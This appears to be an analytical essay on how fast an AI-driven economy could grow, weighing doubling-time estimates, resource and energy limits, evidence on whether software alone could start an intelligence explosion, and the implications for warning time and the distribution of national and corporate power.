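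Growth could later be faster than in the table. When Binder allowed production methods to change, he estimated a doubling time of four to eight months using existing or older technology. Automated firms would no longer need offices, driver's cabs or payroll systems. They could also build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because in a fast-growing economy a machine built to last 30 years would be a tiny part of the total for most of that time. Some methods from 1947 would become attractive again because they used more labour and less machinery. This estimate is less secure than those in the table because it extrapolates a long way from today's prices and doesn't recalculate the effects of resource depletion.

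### Minerals, oil and energy

Rapid growth would force mining companies to use poorer deposits. The average grade of copper ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Copper mining would need about 1.4 times as much capital per tonne if the economy doubled, and 3.3 times as much if the economy grew tenfold. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that more expensive metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings, because mining is such a small part of the economy. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring.

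New mines take about three years to build, but the economy could double faster than that because companies could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. They would have to start building when the economy was an eighth of its later size, which is feasible because mining is only about 1% of output.

Land is a more distant limit. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the sunlight reaching Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people use, and that most of it falls on the oceans and Antarctica. He thought the final limit on Earth would be waste heat, which would warm the planet if industry kept expanding.

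Oil would run short much sooner. The world has used about half of its recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth more than Binder's table shows. In the table, he allows for depletion and cleaner energy by doubling the capital that mining and drilling need, which leaves the growth rate at 0.70. At projected 2030 costs, he gets a rate of 0.45 with solar panels and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, or doubling times of about 1.5 and 1.4 years, before accounting for construction lags and consumption. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would therefore take longer than 1.2 years to double, and Binder puts the doubling time at today's costs closer to two years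 than one.

Energy systems also have to generate as much energy as went into building them. Shulman said the best solar cells do this in less than a year, and in about eight months in sunny deserts. Building new panel factories quickly would lengthen this time, but he expected better technology to bring the doubling time down to about a month. He noted that the price of solar panels had fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to around $1. A fall in price is poor evidence for a shorter doubling time, since it may come from cheaper labour rather than lower energy use.

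Binder's calculation from the physical materials gives Shulman's estimate better support. Counting the energy needed to build the factories, he finds that solar power could double in ten days to a month if panels had to last only one year instead of 25. His design depends on thin solar cells that no one yet makes on a large scale, and he allows for decades of engineering progress. The calculation also covers only energy, and robots and chips might take longer to double because their supply chains are much longer.

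### Economic and political objections

Economists often argue that the parts of the economy AI can't improve would come to dominate spending and hold back growth, an example of the Baumol effect. Shulman replied that farming shrank from most of the economy to a small part of it, and people still became far richer. Binder adds that the scarcity of human singers or babysitters does not limit steel production.

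The objection is stronger if some factory work is hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before running out of workers. This assumes that people from every other job could learn the remaining task. If that task needed a rare skill, growth would stop much sooner.

Some processes, such as cooling metal and growing crystals, also take time however many workers are available. Shulman looked for an essential process that would prevent rapid growth and found no good candidate. He thought chip factories could expand much faster than they do, because expansion is now limited by owners' fear that demand will fall and by the years it takes to train skilled staff.

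Governments could still forbid the expansion. Shulman expects the gains in income and military power to be so large that some country would welcome it, as the United Arab Emirates welcomed rapid construction in Dubai. He thinks this makes automated industry harder to stop than nuclear power, which never offered one country such an advantage over the rest. But such a country would need advanced chips, and Shulman points out that the United States and its partners already restrict chip exports. A few governments acting together could therefore delay the expansion longer than his example implies.

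Most economists expect much less growth. Binder mentions a widely cited forecast that AI will add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, and objects that it effectively assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. Shulman has found that economists who reject rapid growth often assume that AI will fail at some jobs. In standard growth models, output can grow explosively once investment can produce workers as well as machines. So the main dispute is over whether AI will be able to do all the work. Binder assumes it will, and his data can't test that assumption.

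A forum user who shared the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) similarly complained that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does little to establish how likely it is. The criticism is fair, since we can't infer from a maximum growth rate how much of their output people would choose to reinvest. Binder's answer, which Forethought lists among the episode's topics, is that competition would make restraint unstable. He calculates that if two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years. That would give rival governments a strong reason to reinvest, though they could also agree to limit the race.

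## Whether robots come after an intelligence explosion or are needed to start it

Binder's growth rates are for an economy that already has AI able to do human work. They don't show whether AI could reach that level, or go well beyond it, before robots spread. Forethought expects an industrial explosion in a world that "already has greatly increased cognitive capabilities", so in its account robots come after the intelligence explosion.

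Robots could come after automated AI research just because hardware takes longer to build, and AI progress might still not take off until they arrived. The order therefore doesn't show that an intelligence explosion can start without robots. It could do so only if better software speeds up software research enough. How far it could then go depends on how much software can still improve on existing chips.

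Davidson and colleagues describe two scenarios in which robots come last but play very different roles. In the first, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and better or more numerous chips drive slower explosions later. In the second, better software and chip designs aren't enough. A full-stack intelligence explosion begins at roughly the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024 and builds up to doublings within months only after AI and robots start to expand chip production.

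The argument that an intelligence explosion can start without robots has three premises: AI can do AI research without them, *r* is above 1 with a fixed stock of chips, and experiments do not run short of computing power.

### AI doing AI research

AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, and AI already does much of the routine part. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. METR's examination of Anthropic suggests that AI has sped up research as well as coding, at least on well-defined tasks.

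The main objection is that a job involves more than its most visible task. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, made this argument in a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Erdil's example was travel agents, who spend only a small part of their time booking flights. Writing code may be a similarly misleading measure of AI research, since people at AI labs still set the priorities and judge the results. Binder says his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

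Erdil also thought that AI might learn new skills most efficiently from wide use, as when ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better. But chatbots can collect such data without robots. Robots would help only if the missing data concerned the physical world, and this is the strongest assumption of the three, because AI research still needs people mostly for their judgement.

### Returns on a fixed stock of chips

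Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch's estimates for several areas of AI, which run from 0.8 to 3.5, and put the chance that software progress would accelerate by itself at about 50%.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill examined the evidence. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates of *r* were above 1 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but the uncertainty was very large in all three.

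Ho and Whitfill's second measure of research effort combines computing power and staff at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, giving computing power about two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third. In continuous growth rates, spending on computing power grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and the software efficiency of language models by 1.1. Research effort therefore grew by about 1.15 a year, and *r* is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or just under 1.

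Both measures miss some of the research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision, and OpenAI builds on academic research. Academic effort probably grew more slowly than effort in companies, so including it would raise *r*. The data on results are also limited. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume that it was steady.

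*r* is also hard to interpret because most models of an intelligence explosion treat better AI as more AI workers, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a gain in intelligence is worth. Endless copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would hardly have advanced research. One reader of Davidson and Houlden complained that the formal presentation hides how much of their forecast is guesswork, with half the inputs to one estimate coming from five laboratory employees. We can't tell from the evidence whether *r* is above or below 1, so even odds seem reasonable.

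### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill use a standard economic formula to show how much this could matter. In it, research input is *K*^(2/3) × *L*^(1/3), where *K* is the computing power available for experiments and *L* is the work of human or AI researchers. The two-thirds exponent comes from their guess that 59 to 75% of research spending goes to computing power.

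If *K* stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 26%. An *r* measured from both inputs would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are lower. The estimate from OpenAI's data drops to about 0.3. If researchers and computing power can't replace each other at all beyond some point, research eventually grows only as fast as computing power, whatever the value of *r*.

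This correction doesn't apply to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, which already counts only cognitive effort. But it explains why two groups can reach opposite conclusions from similar records of progress.

Besiroglu gave several reasons to think computing power matters a great deal. Traditional software has improved by about 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware, and AI software began to improve faster when companies started using much more computing power. Most advances come from laboratories with many chips. Some of the most important, including the transformer design behind today's language models, were ways to use chips better.

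Patel answered that two things can grow together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far fewer chips. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. He described a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers said they would achieve about a third as much with a thirtieth of their computing power. Under Ho and Whitfill's formula, they would achieve only a tenth as much. The formula would match the researchers' answer if the exponent on computing power were about a third instead of two-thirds, and an *r* of 1.5 would then be enough for acceleration.

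Erdil replied that a researcher with few chips still learns from colleagues who have many. No one has seen what happens when a whole industry loses most of its computing power, so the survey probably understates the effect. Shulman expected AI researchers to avoid some of the experiments that need the most computing power by working with small networks, but that helps only if the results carry over to large ones.

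Ho and Whitfill propose two ways to test whether scarce computing power would hold back AI research. Companies could give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare what they discover, or check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Besiroglu said that some laboratories already give different teams different amounts but haven't published the results. Until they do, scarce computing power remains the best reason to doubt that better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

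### When software is not enough

If *r* is too low or experiments are too expensive, AI progress could still accelerate with better chips. If better chips weren't enough either, it would need more chips and the energy to run them. Davidson and colleagues give rough odds for each case, along with the room for growth in effective compute:

| Kind of intelligence explosion | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
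|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 10^12 |
| AI-technology | 75% | 10^18 |
| Full-stack | 90% | 10^23 |

The odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. Each kind of intelligence explosion includes the feedback loops of the one before, so the difference between their odds is how often the added loop would be decisive. On these figures, software would be enough in 50% of cases, better chip designs would make the difference in another 25%, and the physical automation of chip production would do so in 15%. In the remaining 10%, progress would never accelerate.

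Even that may be too high, because people can build more chips without robots. Shulman noted that Nvidia accounted for less than 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2021, so existing factories had room to make more than ten times as many AI chips. Robots are needed to start an intelligence explosion only if human workers, including those directed by AI, can't expand production fast enough.

An intelligence explosion could be a long way off if it needs robots to start. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thought it more likely than not that AI would be self-sufficient within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gave a median estimate of 50 years and said that physical technology always takes longer than people expect.

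### How far software could go

Patel asked Shulman whether software alone could produce an explosion if hardware stopped improving. Shulman replied that companies would then build many more chips of the same design, but he didn't say yes or no. A chip factory now makes most of its profit in the few years before its technology falls behind, but without new designs it could keep making leading chips for much longer. Suppliers could switch to mass production, and the capital cost of a chip might fall tenfold. The energy to run the chip would cost as much as before and would become the limit.

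This answer is about making more chips, so it doesn't settle the question. He was clearer elsewhere in the conversation, where he said he thought software could go "very far" on the hardware of a giant training run, past the point of superintelligence. He expected gains to run out eventually because "you can't do any better than the best".

Shulman imagined training runs that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, on enough chips to run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds. The software explosion he describes needs no robots, but it comes after people have built all that hardware. If AI still couldn't take over the research after that build-up, he expected progress to slow to the pace at which the economy could supply more resources.

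Davidson and colleagues think software has even more room to improve. They suppose that the first AI to match top humans takes 10^29 operations to train, about 100,000 times as many as a person's brain performs while learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold improvement, and they guess that software could then improve another ten-million-fold. The human brain shows that the first gain is possible, but no existing example demonstrates the second. Shulman's case is safer because it relies on AI's ability to copy itself, run faster and train for far longer than a human life, without assuming that software could be much more efficient than the brain.

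Davidson and Houlden expect a more limited acceleration. They give a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, but only a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten. Their forecast moderately supports the view that an intelligence explosion could start without robots, but gives much less support to the idea that software could advance very far before industry changes.

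### Automating everything at once

Besiroglu and Erdil expect explosive economic growth, perhaps above 30% a year, but they don't think an intelligence explosion would cause it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the movement of people into cities. He likewise expects smarter AI to be one change among many.

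They argue that inventions depend on the economy around them. Edison had to test many filaments to get a good light bulb, and then build power stations because homes had no electricity. Aircraft became practical partly because smelting had improved. Nobody 20 years ago had a sketch of a 2025 solar panel, and companies found many of the improvements only by making panels in large numbers. A bigger economy also has more customers to pay for experiments and produces more data.

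Erdil put rough numbers on the argument, using economists' estimates that output rises with the 0.6 power of labour and the 0.3 power of capital. Ten times as much labour alone would raise output about fourfold, and ten times as much capital alone would double it. Ten times as much of both would raise it about eightfold. Cheap AI workers would therefore produce much more if factories and equipment increased along with them.

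Patel suggested that robots could do all this building and learning in one place, such as a desert full of factories. Erdil found that "much more plausible than a software-only singularity", but thought it would need more than one city because chipmaking draws on materials from all over the world. He also expected companies to prefer wide deployment because it would be more profitable and supply more data. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil debated a colleague over whether superhuman researchers or more widespread changes would transform the economy.

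The history is a good reason to doubt that clever AI in data centres would quickly make everyone richer. It is a weaker objection to a software intelligence explosion, which requires better AI but not better aircraft or solar panels. Their argument about computing power for experiments bears most directly on whether such an explosion would happen.

Besiroglu also conceded to Patel that the chance of a software-only explosion would be "quite high" if AI that matched humans arrived in 2027, because such early success would have to come from software. He and Erdil expected AI to need until about 2040 or 2045 to do all remote work, so much of their disagreement with Forethought is about timing. Erdil also doubted that AI had sped up research as much as researchers claimed, but METR's later examination of Anthropic has weakened that doubt.

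### Industrial growth without self-improving AI

An industrial explosion can happen without an intelligence explosion. Binder assumes that AI can do human work at a competitive cost, but not that it improves itself or invents anything. People could develop this AI slowly and have it ready in 2030 or 2050. He argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, because some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and real-time control. Factories could then multiply using existing technology.

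The industrial explosion could also come before the intelligence explosion, reversing the usual order. Binder's growing economy makes computer chips, and within a few doublings it would have far more AI minds than there are people. If the software feedback loop had been too weak to start an intelligence explosion on the original chips, the additional chips could start one.

In January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argued in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues had similarly given chip production an 80% chance of accelerating by itself, compared with 50% for software.

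Their reason is that the results of copying machines are easier to predict than the results of looking for new ideas. Twice as many robots, with twice as many factories and mines, can build twice as much. If the robots also improve their own design at all, each doubling comes faster than the last. Software progress isn't certain to speed up in this way, because *r* may be below 1. Raw materials could become harder to extract, but innovation has more than made up for that in the past.

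The argument is sound, but it applies only once machines can do every essential job in the supply chain. Physical industry is therefore more likely than software to accelerate once its essential jobs are automated, but software is likely to reach that point sooner.

### Warning time and power

If software is enough to start an intelligence explosion, progress could speed up before most people knew. Ho and Whitfill point out that a company could use its best AI for its own research instead of selling it. An explosion that needed new chip factories, mines and power stations would be much easier to notice. Governments would at first have years to respond, but less time with each doubling.

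What drives an intelligence explosion would also affect who gained power. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen first in the United States and to favour the few companies that own the best algorithms and the most chips. If the explosion depended on better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share the advantage. A full-stack explosion would spread power across many more industries and could favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser regulation.

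Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to human-level AI but win the one to industrial dominance. This depends partly on how long the leading country's advantage in software lasts. If software progress soon slowed, other countries could catch up while their factories were still multiplying. If progress continued, the leader could use better AI to design better factories, and could refuse to sell the AI or its chips.

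The size of each country's industry at the start also matters. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times the production of its rival. A rival that began with four times as much suitable industry would cancel that lead. A country slightly behind in AI could therefore win with a large enough industrial base, but only if its AI were good enough to run the factories.

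In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson argues that the leading country in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth, without fighting. He thinks the United States could pass half of world output, and so could China if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-up. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so they could also gain a decisive advantage as a bloc.

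Spreading power among more countries and companies would not necessarily give ordinary people more of it. Binder notes that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some leverage. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people. He warns that if robots did the work and the fighting, any government could do so.
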